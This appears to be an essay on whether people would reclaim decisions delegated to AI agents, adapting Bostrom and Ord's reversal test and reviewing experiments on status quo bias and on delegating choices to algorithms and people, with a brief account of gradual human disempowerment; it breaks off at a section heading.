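# Would people take back decisions handed to AI? Reversal tests and costless exit offers

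## Why staying does not settle whether people agree

An exit offer is a chance to leave an existing arrangement, such as an offer that lets people or institutions take back decisions they used to make and now leave to an AI system. The offer is costless if accepting it takes almost no money, time or effort. If people get a costless offer and still leave the decision with the AI, that is some evidence that they consent to the arrangement. This check adapts the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord set out in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect bias in favour of the status quo. The strength of the evidence depends on why people stay, since they can have reasons that have little to do with agreement.

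Personal agents, AI programs that act through a user's own accounts, often without waiting for a request, illustrate the difficulty clearly. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on what the user connects, and have come with a $20-a-month subscription since December 2, 2026, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday jobs such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. Meta (2026) advertises similar services from its rival agent, Muse, which fills out forms, books travel and negotiates for the user.

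Suppose someone connects an inbox, a calendar and a payment card to one of these agents. The agent writes to the landlord, reorders the groceries and changes internet provider when the price goes up. Months later it still does all of this, and the person has never asked to take any of these tasks back. Leaving would be easy, at least formally. Meta lets people change Muse's access or disconnect a service whenever they want, and a user can pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The person may well agree with the arrangement, but the fact that they have stayed doesn't establish that they do.

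The approvals people give along the way do not settle whether they agree, either. Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex. Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before. This design is sensible, but the approvals are poor evidence of whether users agree to the arrangement as a whole, because some come from habit and Muse may never ask again about a task authorised once.

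For one household the stakes are modest, perhaps a worse broadband contract. The larger worry is the combined effect of many such transfers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over society through small steps, without any AI seizing power. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can neglect human interests entirely. AI that does the work better or more cheaply weakens that need. Competition then pushes each firm and state to hand over more, because those that hold back fall behind. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, as when companies grown rich on AI use the money to shape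 policy. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a compounding accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever makes them.

Such a loss might draw few complaints, which makes it hard to recognise. In one version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks, and growth hides the shift. There is also little to compare it with, since nobody has seen a modern economy that can do without human labour. People complain when they feel worse off, and everyone who has handed over their bills may feel better off, perhaps rightly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) says explicitly that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) locates the existential danger in the permanent loss of the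 means to revise these arrangements, whoever performs the tasks. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether people who leave decisions with AI are choosing not to take them back or have become unable to.

### Revealed preference and the pull of the status quo

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. Someone who passes a tea stall every morning to buy coffee at the same price prefers coffee, whatever they say in a survey. By the same reasoning, a person who could take back the bills with a few taps, and doesn't, prefers to leave them with the agent. This is a reasonable way to start, because complaining takes little effort and plenty of people complain about things they would hate to give up.

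Staying is weaker evidence of agreement if people favour an option merely because they already have it. Bostrom and Ord call this status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite three studies as evidence of this bias.

In one experiment, students filled out a short questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar as a reward. Anyone could then swap by raising a card marked "Trade". Chance had decided who got which, so about half the students should have been holding the item they liked less, however popular mugs were. If 70 percent of students prefer mugs, for example, then 30 percent of the mug group and 70 percent of the chocolate group have the wrong reward, which is half of all students when the groups are equal in size. Yet about 90 percent kept what they had. In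 a similar experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, reproduced on a Harvard page on *legal theory*, the share of people who favoured a mug over a candy bar ranged from 10 to 89 percent, depending on what they started with.

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser got a similar result with imaginary money. They asked participants to imagine inheriting a large sum and choosing between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some participants read that much of the money was already in one of these, and that the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. Participants were much more likely to choose an option when it was the existing investment. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) reran four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios with a little over 600 American participants across two preregistered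 experiments. They found strong support for the bias in three of the four, including the investment scenario.

In the last study, researchers asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. Some customers had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable power, 60.2 percent kept their own combination and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable power, 58.3 percent kept theirs and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service that the first group had.

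Bostrom and Ord note that a student who has grown fond of a mug in the past few minutes makes no mistake by keeping it, so the mug results may show attachment rather than bias. They think attachment is a less likely explanation for the portfolio and electricity results, but they grant that irrationality is hard to prove and that any single study has other explanations. The California result has an obvious alternative explanation, since the households were not randomly assigned to their service and a family used to blackouts may have bought a generator, which makes reliable power worth less to it.

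Later work has challenged the explanation for the mug result more than the result itself. The result is usually called the endowment effect, meaning that people value a thing more once they own it. It is usually explained by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, instead attributed people's reluctance to swap to the experimental procedures, and concluded that it is not evidence for loss aversion or for the endowment effect as a theory. For instance, a participant might take the gift as a hint about which item is better.

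Kübler (2022) ran the experiment in a large German household survey instead of a classroom. Respondents received either a towel or a notebook at random, and 32 percent exchanged it when given the chance at the end of the interview. Half would be expected to trade if ownership made no difference, but the shortfall is less than half as large as with the mugs. Loss aversion was unrelated to whether people traded. Trading did predict whether they later moved house, however, so reluctance to swap a towel seems to be related to larger decisions. People also differ in how loss-averse they are, and *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* attributes some of the conflict between earlier experiments to researchers having assumed that everyone is loss-averse.

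People tend to keep what they have, by an amount that varies with the person and the procedure, and nobody has a settled explanation for this. For anyone who wants to use exit offers as a test of consent, the most troubling finding is that most people stayed even though leaving was already nearly costless. The students only had to raise a card, the investors faced negligible fees, and the electricity customers were answering a survey.

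### Other reasons to stay

The person with the internet bill may stay because they endorse the arrangement, meaning they know what the agent does, could do it themselves, and think it's better to have the agent do it. Companies selling agents would like this explanation to be true, and for many users it probably is.

A person may leave the agent in charge out of inertia, which would look the same as agreement from outside. They may have meant to look at the settings since spring, or forgotten that the agent handles the bill. Inexperience can also keep people from taking the decision back. Someone who has never compared broadband contracts can easily overestimate how unpleasant or difficult it is, and since the agent took over before they tried, nothing has corrected the mistake.

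Losing a skill takes time. Someone who once knew the providers, the usual discounts and when to threaten to leave may have forgotten all of it after two years of letting an agent handle the bill. Leaving the bill to the agent is now the better choice, and they may sincerely say so, but it is better partly because they handed the bill over earlier.

With altered preference, the arrangement changes what the person wants or believes. For example, someone who used to take pride in running their own affairs may no longer see the point. Judging such a change requires deciding whether the person's earlier or later preferences count. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI, uses the earlier ones. Its index of disempowerment takes what the person could have attained at the outset without an adviser and subtracts the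 expected value of how things go after a period of advice, with both valued by the person's initial preferences. A positive result means the person has ended up worse off by those preferences. The paper analyzes the case where someone's goals stay the same while their power to achieve them declines, and leaves shifting goals to future work. Shifting goals are the harder case for an exit offer too, because the person who answers it already has the new preferences.

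Finally, other people's choices can keep someone in an arrangement. Axios reports that services are preparing for many AI agents that persistently try to get tickets and reservations for their users, and that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them. Where no such rule exists, diners who book by hand compete with software that checks constantly. A diner might therefore keep using an agent while preferring that nobody used one.

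### When a person leaves

A simple rule brings these explanations together. Let *S* be the value a person sees in making the decision themselves, *A* the value they see in leaving it to the AI, and *c* the cost of switching. The person leaves only if they notice the offer and

*S* − *A* > *c*.

Both *S* and *A* are perceived values that depend on the person's beliefs and preferences, and *S* also depends on their skill. A costless exit sets *c* to zero and changes nothing else in the rule.

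Some made-up figures, in dollars a year, show how much that leaves. Suppose everyone in the table below values the agent's handling of the bill at 80 and that switching costs 30.

| Reason for staying | Value the person sees in handling the bill (*S*) | If switching costs 30 | If switching is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 50 | Stays | Stays |
| Inertia: the effort of switching | 100 | Stays | Leaves |
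| Inertia: never notices the offer | 100 | Stays | Stays |
| Inexperience | 60, though a trial would show 100 | Stays | Stays |
| Lost skill | 60, down from 100 | Stays | Stays |
| Altered preference | 60, down from 100 when they still liked to choose | Stays | Stays |
| Other people's choices | 60, down from 100 before others had agents | Stays | Stays |

Making it effortless to leave changes one row, because the person held back only by the effort now leaves. We learn that this person wasn't content, although they had seemed so while they stayed. Everyone else stays, and an observer can't tell the person who endorses the arrangement from the five who stay for other reasons.

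Status quo bias also fits into the rule, by raising *A* rather than *c*. If the agent's handling of the bill seems 25 dollars better just because it is already in place, *A* rises from 80 to 105, and someone who values their own handling at 100 will turn down a free exit. Something like this may have happened with the mugs. Indifferent people also stay, because when *S* equals *A* they have no reason to raise the card. Some of the Germans who went home with the wrong towel may not have cared which towel they got, and some people who never take back their internet bill may not care who handles it.

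## Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, applied to control over decisions

Bostrom and Ord developed the reversal test for a debate about whether to raise human intelligence through genetic engineering if it were safe and affordable. Some critics think the long-term consequences would be bad on balance, for instance because smarter people would invent more destructive weapons or become bored more quickly. Nobody can calculate such consequences, so both sides rely partly on intuition, and status quo bias may shape the critics' intuitions. Bostrom and Ord offer the test as a way to check whether it does.

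### The simple test

The reversal test applies to someone who thinks that changing a parameter (a quantity that could go up or down) in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, they need to explain why no change could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. For example, most people who oppose raising intelligence would presumably also oppose lowering it, so they need to explain why the present level is the right one.

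The reasoning behind this concerns local optima. Let *V*(*x*) be how good things are overall when the parameter has the value *x*, and let *x*₀ be its value today. Someone who opposes a small change *d* in either direction believes that

*V*(*x*₀ + *d*) < *V*(*x*₀) and *V*(*x*₀ − *d*) < *V*(*x*₀).

This makes today's value a local optimum, better than the values just around it. Most points on a curve are not local optima, because a small increase would help where the curve slopes upward and a small decrease would help where it slopes downward. A curve usually has only a few peaks, so it would be a coincidence if today's value were at one, unless something had put it there. An office kept at 21 degrees may well be at its best temperature, because somebody set the thermostat and adjusted it when people complained.

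Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the argument weakens as the proposed change grows. As a simple model, suppose the parameter runs from 0 to 100 and *V* has a single symmetrical peak, equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A step of size *d* makes things worse in both directions only if the peak lies within *d*/2 of today's value. Unless today's value is near one end of the range, the probability of this is *d* percent. For a one-point step that is 1 percent, so anyone who opposes the step in both directions is claiming something unlikely. The probability rises to 30 percent for a 30-point step, which makes opposing it in both directions much less suspicious.

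### Four ways to meet the challenge

People who defend the present value may have a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible explanations and argue that none of them justifies keeping intelligence at its present level.

Evolution could have set a human trait near its best value, as a thermostat does with temperature. The average size of the human heart relative to the body, for example, is probably close to optimal, because natural selection would have removed a worse ratio. But this is a reason to leave a trait alone only if the environment has stayed the same in the relevant respects, and often it hasn't. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce and harms them now that it is plentiful. A larger brain once needed more energy than our ancestors could easily spare. Evolution may also never have produced the best value, and it selects for reproduction rather than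 well-being.

Transition costs can justify keeping a parameter at its current value even when another value would be better. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior, but the United States might still be right to keep its own units because switching would be so expensive. Bostrom and Ord reply that such costs occur only once, while the benefits of greater intelligence would last.

A third defence appeals to risk. If a change has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 units of value and a 10 percent chance of losing 200, the expected result is a loss of 11, so it is better to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty also covers results much better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or modern medicine.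 Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, is less sure that the tribe should be enthusiastic. Its members would probably live longer, a clear benefit. But people in pre-industrial societies seem at least as happy as people in industrial ones, so there is no good reason to expect the cleverer tribe to be happier.

The last defence draws on person-affecting ethics. In the form Bostrom and Ord discuss, it holds that we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, we may have no moral reason to create people with better lives or to turn ourselves into radically different people. Bostrom and Ord reply that a modest improvement would benefit people who exist now, and that these people would also gain if the next generation cured more diseases. Even a large change need not be bad for the person who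 changes, since children change enormously as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

### Poison in the water

Transition costs and risks are hard to weigh, and status quo bias can affect the weighing too. Bostrom and Ord therefore added the double reversal test, illustrating it with a story. A chemical enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will recover from the damage, keep the benefit of the therapy and end up more intelligent than before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this.

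The general procedure goes as follows:

1. Start with someone who thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall.
2. Describe a natural factor that is about to push the parameter up or down, and ask whether people should intervene to keep it where it is.
3. If they say yes, describe a later time when the factor is about to vanish, and ask whether it would be good to reverse the intervention.
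4. If they say no, there is a strong case, though one that further argument could defeat, that the intervention would have been good even without the natural factor.

The story works by separating two meanings of "the status quo". One is the present value of the parameter, which people preserve by taking the therapy. The other is whatever happens if nobody acts, which they preserve by leaving the water alone. In the original debate the two coincide, so someone attached to either will oppose enhancement. Bostrom and Ord add that anyone who refuses to poison the water has already accepted the transition costs and risks of a more intelligent population.

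A preference for the status quo sometimes passes the test. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, there might be reason to give people growth hormone, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height. The same fact might be a reason to stop giving the hormone if the threat then ended. Someone who answers this way consistently prefers the present height and can explain why.

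### The share of decisions made by people

Nobody appears to have applied either test to decisions handed to AI in published work, so the adaptation below is new. Its parameter is the share of decisions in some area of life that people make.

In an imaginary city office that decides claims for housing benefit, an AI system settles 60 percent of claims and caseworkers settle the rest. An official thinks it would be bad if caseworkers decided 45 percent, because claimants would wait longer, and also bad if they decided 35 percent, because the office would miss unusual circumstances. Both worries are reasonable, but the official still has to explain why they happen to balance at 40 percent.

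If the official can't explain why 40 percent is right, the test gives less guidance here than it does for intelligence. Almost everyone agrees that making people less intelligent would be bad, so a critic who can't defend the present level can only argue for raising it. People disagree more about human control. Some would take many decisions back from AI, while others think a well-designed AI should make more of them. An official who fails the test therefore has reason to think 40 percent is wrong, but no reason yet to raise it rather than lower it.

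The defences also change when we apply the test to decisions instead of intelligence. Something like evolution shapes how offices divide their work, because managers try arrangements and keep those that succeed. But this process favours whatever is cheap and fast, much as natural selection favours reproduction, and AI systems now change so quickly that a sensible division may soon be out of date. Transition costs are often a good reason to wait, since offices have to train staff and rewrite procedures. Risk could matter a great deal if decisions are harder to take back than to hand over, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but that is a reason against handing over more and doesn't explain why the office shouldn't take some back now. Person-affecting ethics has less bearing, because reassigning a decision creates no new people. Its closest counterpart is the worry that an arrangement may change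 what the people in it want.

The status quo is also unclear when the human share of decisions is already falling. An official who opposes any change might mean that the share should stay at 40 percent, which could take deliberate effort. Or the official might mean that the office should keep buying each new version of the software, as it does now, in which case people might decide 30 percent of claims two years from now.

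A single percentage also leaves out much of what people care about. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, from booking travel to supporting someone in emotional distress. People were more willing to delegate in travel and communication than in health or professional matters. In their own words, many said they would let an AI carry out much of a task as long as they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation combines who carries out the task, how much people and AI work together, who leads and who has authority.

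In the benefits office, a caseworker with authority over refusals might sign ones that the AI has researched and written. Two honest observers could disagree about who decided those claims, and so report different figures for the share of decisions made by humans. It makes more sense to apply the test to something narrower, such as how often a person has the final say when the office refuses a claim.

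### A law and a backup

For the double reversal test, suppose the office makes 100 decisions a day. The AI makes 40 routine grants and 20 refusals, while caseworkers settle 20 renewals and 20 disputed claims. The official still thinks people should make 40 percent of the decisions.

A company then sells the city a second AI system that takes over renewals, which would cut the human share of decisions to 20 percent. To keep the share at 40 percent, the city council passes a law under which only people may refuse a claim. Three years later the company goes bankrupt, its system shuts down and caseworkers go back to handling renewals. With the law still in force, people make 60 percent of the decisions. Should the council repeal the law?

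If the official says no, there is a case for the law even in a city that never bought the second system, and the original objection to more human control looks doubtful. If the official says yes and can explain why, the preference for 40 percent has passed the test, like the preference for the present height. But the test works only if the threat ends for reasons unrelated to the law. If the company left the market because of the law, repeal might bring it back, so the official could sensibly keep the law as protection while still believing that 40 percent is best.

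The test can also support delegating more to AI. Suppose a fault stops the original AI from handling refusals, so caseworkers take them on and the human share rises to 60 percent. To free up the caseworkers' time, the office gives renewals to a backup AI, which brings the share back to 40 percent. Engineers then repair the fault, and the original AI handles refusals again while the backup continues to do renewals, so the human share falls to 20 percent. The official must now decide whether to switch off the backup. If the official would keep it, there is a case for delegating more even if the fault had never occurred.

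| Stage | Human share when the countermeasure is a law | Human share when the countermeasure is a backup AI |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% |
| Something outside the office's control changes | 20%: a new system takes over renewals | 60%: a fault leaves refusals to caseworkers |
| The city or office responds | 40%: only people may refuse claims | 40%: the backup handles renewals |
| The outside change ends and the response stays | 60% | 20% |

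Someone who would keep the law and switch off the backup favours more human control. Someone who would repeal the law and keep the backup favours more delegation. Someone who would undo both responses does seem to think 40 percent is right.

An official might also keep both the law and the backup. Taken literally, these choices imply that 60 percent and 20 percent are both better than 40, which contradicts the official's original view. The obvious explanation is that the official leaves in place whatever is already running. This is status quo bias again, this time in favor of what happens when nobody acts. Someone who used only the story about the law would have mistaken it for support for human control.

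A more flattering possibility is that the official thinks a person should decide refusals, because a family can lose its home if it is refused, and that an AI does the dull work of renewals well. An office that had both the law and the backup would leave refusals and disputed claims to people, which again makes 40 percent. The official had the right share but was wrong about which decisions should be in it.

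### Objections to the tests

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, one of the earlier critics whom Clarke cites, objected in 2007 that the simple test presents a false choice between believing that human nature can't be improved and endorsing cognitive enhancement. He also thought that Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He argued that people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence of a threat, while people who decline to prepare for a speculative technology have to prove that they are unbiased. Nordmann compared this to the creationist argument that schools should teach creationism because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

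Clarke replies that the comparison fails. Creationists want equal treatment so as to avoid the overwhelming evidence for evolution, and there is no comparable evidence against enhancement for Bostrom and Ord to avoid. The test also poses a less stark choice than Nordmann suggests, because someone can reject enhancement and still pass. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children's traits. Such a critic is not defending the present level of influence and does not have to explain why it would happen to be the best one.

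The complaint about speculation is weaker for the benefits office, where the AI is already at work and both options are available now. Nordmann's worry about the burden of proof still applies there. Under the simple test, only people who defend the AI's present share of decisions have to justify their position. A software company that wants the AI to decide everything passes without showing that this would be good, and so does a campaigner who wants the AI removed. The test can expose a weak defence of the status quo, but anyone who proposes a change still has to argue for it separately.

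Nordmann conceded that the charge of a false choice doesn't apply straightforwardly to the double test. He objected instead to treating a human being as a set of parameters to be optimised separately. The example of the official who cares about refusals gives this objection some support, because it was a mistake to ask about the human share alone.

Another critic, Christian Weidemann, argued that the double test can obscure how transition costs compare with benefits, which may be the practical question. His point applies to the law on refusals. Suppose a city spends $10 million training caseworkers to decide refusals, and the law then brings a net benefit of $1 million a year for five years, after which the city replaces the whole benefit scheme. A city that has already trained its staff should keep the law, since it can't recover the $10 million, but a city that hasn't should not pass the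 law, because it would spend $10 million to gain $5 million. Under the double test, the first city's decision would wrongly count as a reason for the second to pass the law. Bostrom and Ord avoid this difficulty in the original story by assuming that the therapy is affordable and that most of the adjustment comes after the poison has gone. For decisions about AI, it seems safer to ask the official both about keeping the law and about the cost of introducing it.

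Clarke thinks that the reversal test needs rewording, that defenders of the status quo have at least one more way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge some limits. Their tests deal with consequences, so the tests can't settle whether people have, for example, a right to a human judge. They also concede that some values of a parameter are local optima for reasons unrelated to bias. If someone's life is going exactly as well as the average, making it either better or worse would create inequality, so a person who cares only about equality should oppose both changes.

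Bostrom and Ord also restrict the tests to continuous parameters, but many decisions handed to AI are all or nothing. A customer whose agent already chooses the internet provider, for example, can't delegate that choice any further.

### From judgments to exit offers

A different reversal works for all-or-nothing choices. It swaps the option people already have with the one they would have to choose. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and asked whether they would plug in. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested also asking people whether they would unplug if they were already plugged in. They expected most people to say no to both questions, and later experiments have largely confirmed this.

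Two sets of experiments have made a similar swap between people and algorithms. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) gave 1,199 participants an invented case about either a college that screens applicants or a company that checks loudspeakers for defects. Some participants read that people had done the job for the past ten years, that about 85 percent of the field relied on people and that the system depended on them. Others read the same about an algorithm. Everyone then read about a test in which either a person or an algorithm made serious mistakes, such as missing 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate, and said whether they would recommend a person or an algorithm for the future.

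In the college case, when people were the convention, 55 percent of participants still recommended people after reading about a person's mistakes, while 11 percent recommended algorithms after reading about identical mistakes by an algorithm. When algorithms were the convention, 18 percent recommended people after a person's mistakes and 19 percent recommended algorithms after an algorithm's. Across both groups, about 72 percent recommended people when people were the convention, compared with 49 percent when algorithms were. In the loudspeaker case, the corresponding shares were 71 and 38 percent.

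These are large shifts, but some of them may be reasonable. A method that has lasted ten years and spread through an industry probably works tolerably well, and replacing something a system depends on has transition costs. Participants still judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's when the algorithm was the convention, although the difference was smaller, so they hadn't simply come to like algorithms.

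Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, tested a swap that included less information and came closer to an exit offer. They analysed 3,971 responses from Americans who imagined awaiting a decision about a loan, a place in a clinical trial, a coffee shop gift card or a traffic fine. The survey software randomly assigned the decision to a person or an algorithm, described how the two compared and offered a free switch. When respondents didn't know the error rates and everything else was equal, 65 percent chose the person. Many changed their minds when the algorithm was faster or offered better terms, such as a fine of $200 instead of the human judge's $300. The initial assignment also affected the choice, more than the importance of the decision did.

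Random assignment lets researchers measure how many people keep whichever option they start with. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of those who start with the algorithm keep it, and 50 percent of those who start with a person switch to the algorithm. The two groups have the same preferences on average, so the 30-point gap comes from the starting point. If starting with the algorithm never makes anyone less likely to end up with it, then 50 percent of all respondents want the algorithm either way, 20 percent want a person either way, and 30 percent keep whichever they start with. If we looked only at those who start with the algorithm, we might conclude that 80 percent prefer it.

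Bambauer and Risch's respondents had been with the assigned decision-maker for only a few minutes, so lost skills or new values can't explain their choices, though they could in real arrangements. But the respondents were imagining the stakes, and someone who would let an algorithm decide an invented loan might feel differently about a real mortgage.

A real exit offer replaces the imagined choice with an actual one and gives it to different people. Bostrom and Ord's tests are meant for an evaluator who judges the consequences for everyone. The official in the benefits office can give reasons for preferring 40 percent, and other people can examine them. An exit offer goes to the people who live with the arrangement, such as the claimants, and shows only whether they leave. Claimants have no duty to explain themselves, so we can't count it against them if they stay without a reason. They may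 also be thinking mostly of themselves, so a claimant whose money arrives sooner when the AI decides might stay even if the city as a whole would be better off with caseworkers.

Bostrom and Ord say that attachment to the status quo doesn't excuse an evaluator's mistaken judgment, since the evaluator's task is to judge soundly. But someone who likes having an agent handle their internet bill has a good reason to leave it with the agent. If they turn down an exit offer for that reason, their refusal looks the same as one caused by the status quo bias that the reversal test is supposed to catch.

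The person's values may also have changed. We read the poisoned-water story in a few minutes, so we judge its start and its end by the same values. Bostrom and Ord do consider whether people in the story might get used to the therapy during the years of poisoning and so mind its effects less afterwards, but they doubt this would make much difference. That possibility is harder to dismiss with a real exit offer, because the person answering has lived through the years in between. Suppose a claimant said at the outset that they would always want a human to decide, and after three years with the AI they turn down a free chance to have one. They may have learned that the AI is fairer than they feared, or they may have stopped caring who decides.

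## What people give up to keep a decision, or to be rid of it

A claimant who never cared who decided would turn down a free exit offer as readily as one who has stopped caring. To interpret a refusal, we need to know how much people value making a decision before anyone else takes it over. Researchers have measured this in small experiments, mostly with gambles, by charging people a fee to choose for themselves. On average people will pay the fee, but a sizeable minority would pay not to choose. More people give a decision away when keeping it means thinking about it.

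### Separating the choice from its result

People often insist on deciding because they expect a better result. Someone who orders their own dinner avoids the risk that a friend will pick a dish they dislike. Researchers who want to know whether people value the choice itself have to remove this advantage. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp first find two options that a person likes equally, then ask how much the person would pay to choose between them instead of letting someone else choose.

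Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values a person puts on the two options, and *q* the probability, as they see it, that the other chooser would pick the first. The most they should pay to choose for themselves is

max(*u*₁, *u*₂) − [*q* *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂] + *d*.

Everything before *d* is the gain from getting the option the person prefers. The last term, *d*, is the value the person places on deciding itself, and it is negative for anyone who would rather not decide. When *u*₁ equals *u*₂, the gain is zero for any value of *q*, so the price equals *d* and doesn't depend on how much the person trusts the other chooser.

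In the first step, each participant made ten choices between two gambles. One always offered a 25 percent chance of 600 points and a 75 percent chance of 1,600 points. The other offered equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize, which a computer program varied until the two gambles were equally attractive to the participant. In the second step, participants saw this pair of gambles and decided, at a series of prices, whether to choose between them or delegate the choice to an anonymous participant. Some prices were negative, which meant that participants received a bonus for choosing.

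Of 1,422 people, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 27.1 percent would pay to have someone else choose, and 19.1 percent would pay for neither. Across everyone, the average net price for getting to choose was 5 percent of the gamble's value. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14 percent on average, and those who wanted someone else to choose would pay 9 percent. Participants seem to have been indifferent between the two gambles, because the 743 who chose split almost evenly between them.

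These shares give a rough baseline for exit offers. Suppose an AI decides exactly as well as the person would, leaving is free, and everyone notices the offer and thinks clearly about it. If people feel about the AI as these participants felt about a stranger, the 27 percent who dislike choosing will stay and the 19 percent who don't mind could go either way, so between 27 and 46 percent would stay even without inertia.

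The baseline depends on who or what takes over the decision. In another experiment, 195 people could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person. The average price people put on choosing fell from 67 points to 33, and 31 percent would pay not to choose. People seem to pay partly to avoid having another person decide for them. Some may like or dislike leaving things to chance, and Freundt and colleagues can't fully separate that from a taste for choosing.

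In a related 2014 study by Herz and the economists Björn Bartling and Ernst Fehr, participants held or gave up the right to decide in a task that also affected other people. The researchers inferred the value of that right from how participants valued the resulting payoffs. This value was higher than the value of choosing in the newer experiments, which fits the claim by Freundt and colleagues that their method removes more of the other motives for wanting control, such as a dislike of unknown odds.

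Their method measures the wish to choose only among people who face an offer to delegate, and some of them might have been happier if the question had never come up. Exit offers have the same limitation. Someone who has never minded that an agent picks their internet provider may start to mind when asked whether they want the decision back.

### Keeping a choice from an algorithm

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) tested whether people would keep control of a decision when an algorithm was likely to do better. Participants repeatedly picked one of two shapes. In some rounds the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one nothing, and in others the right shape avoided a £10 loss. No rule connected the shapes to the results, so participants were right half the time. After 120 rounds on their own, they could hand each choice to an "artificial advisor",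 an algorithm whose success rate and fee appeared on screen. In rounds with a £10 prize, an algorithm that was right 80 percent of the time and charged nothing was worth £8 on average, compared with £5 for a participant's own guess.

Delegating was the better option in half the rounds, but the 50 participants in the analysis delegated in only 29 percent. They kept the choice in almost half the rounds where delegating was better, and delegated in about 5 percent of the rounds where their own guess was worth more. These mistakes cost them an average of about £0.70 in expected value per choice. The pattern was the same for gains and losses.

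Participants gave up money to keep control even after Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accounted for overconfidence. The researchers asked participants how often they thought they were right and used the answers to calculate a control premium, the money a person forgoes to keep control, given how good they believe they are. For example, someone who expects to earn £6 a round alone and starts to delegate only when the adviser is worth £7 has a premium of £1. The researchers conclude that participants knew they were giving up money.

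That conclusion is probably right for many of them, but a participant who had searched for a rule for 120 rounds and found none might reasonably doubt that an algorithm could be right 90 percent of the time.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, which also differed in the number of decisions. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a person. A study that offers only an AI can't separate algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform better, from a reluctance to let anyone else decide. Participants made too little use of both, even when they knew that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Their earlier paper, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, proposed a way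 to measure such preferences in money, using a menu that varies how much people earn by ceding control.

*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) also reports that lenders in a trust game were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated the decision, and least often when an algorithm had made it, partly because they thought the lender had made no effort. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 participants and found more demand for delegating a moral decision to AI than to a person.

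In the bargaining games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants who could use AI suggestions ignored them in 45 to 57 percent of turns. An AI that bargained on their behalf did better. The paper attributes this to humans not intervening, since the underlying AI was no more capable.

The laboratory results may be compatible with surveys in which most people preferred a human decision-maker, because participants faced different choices. Bambauer and Risch found this preference when everything else was equal, and Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, found a strong majority for humans in representative samples from six countries. Survey respondents were choosing who should decide about a loan or a serious risk, and the human was often a professional. In the laboratory, the other person usually had no special standing. A patient may want a doctor rather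 than an algorithm to read a scan and still prefer an algorithm to a stranger for choosing between two gambles.

### When deciding is work

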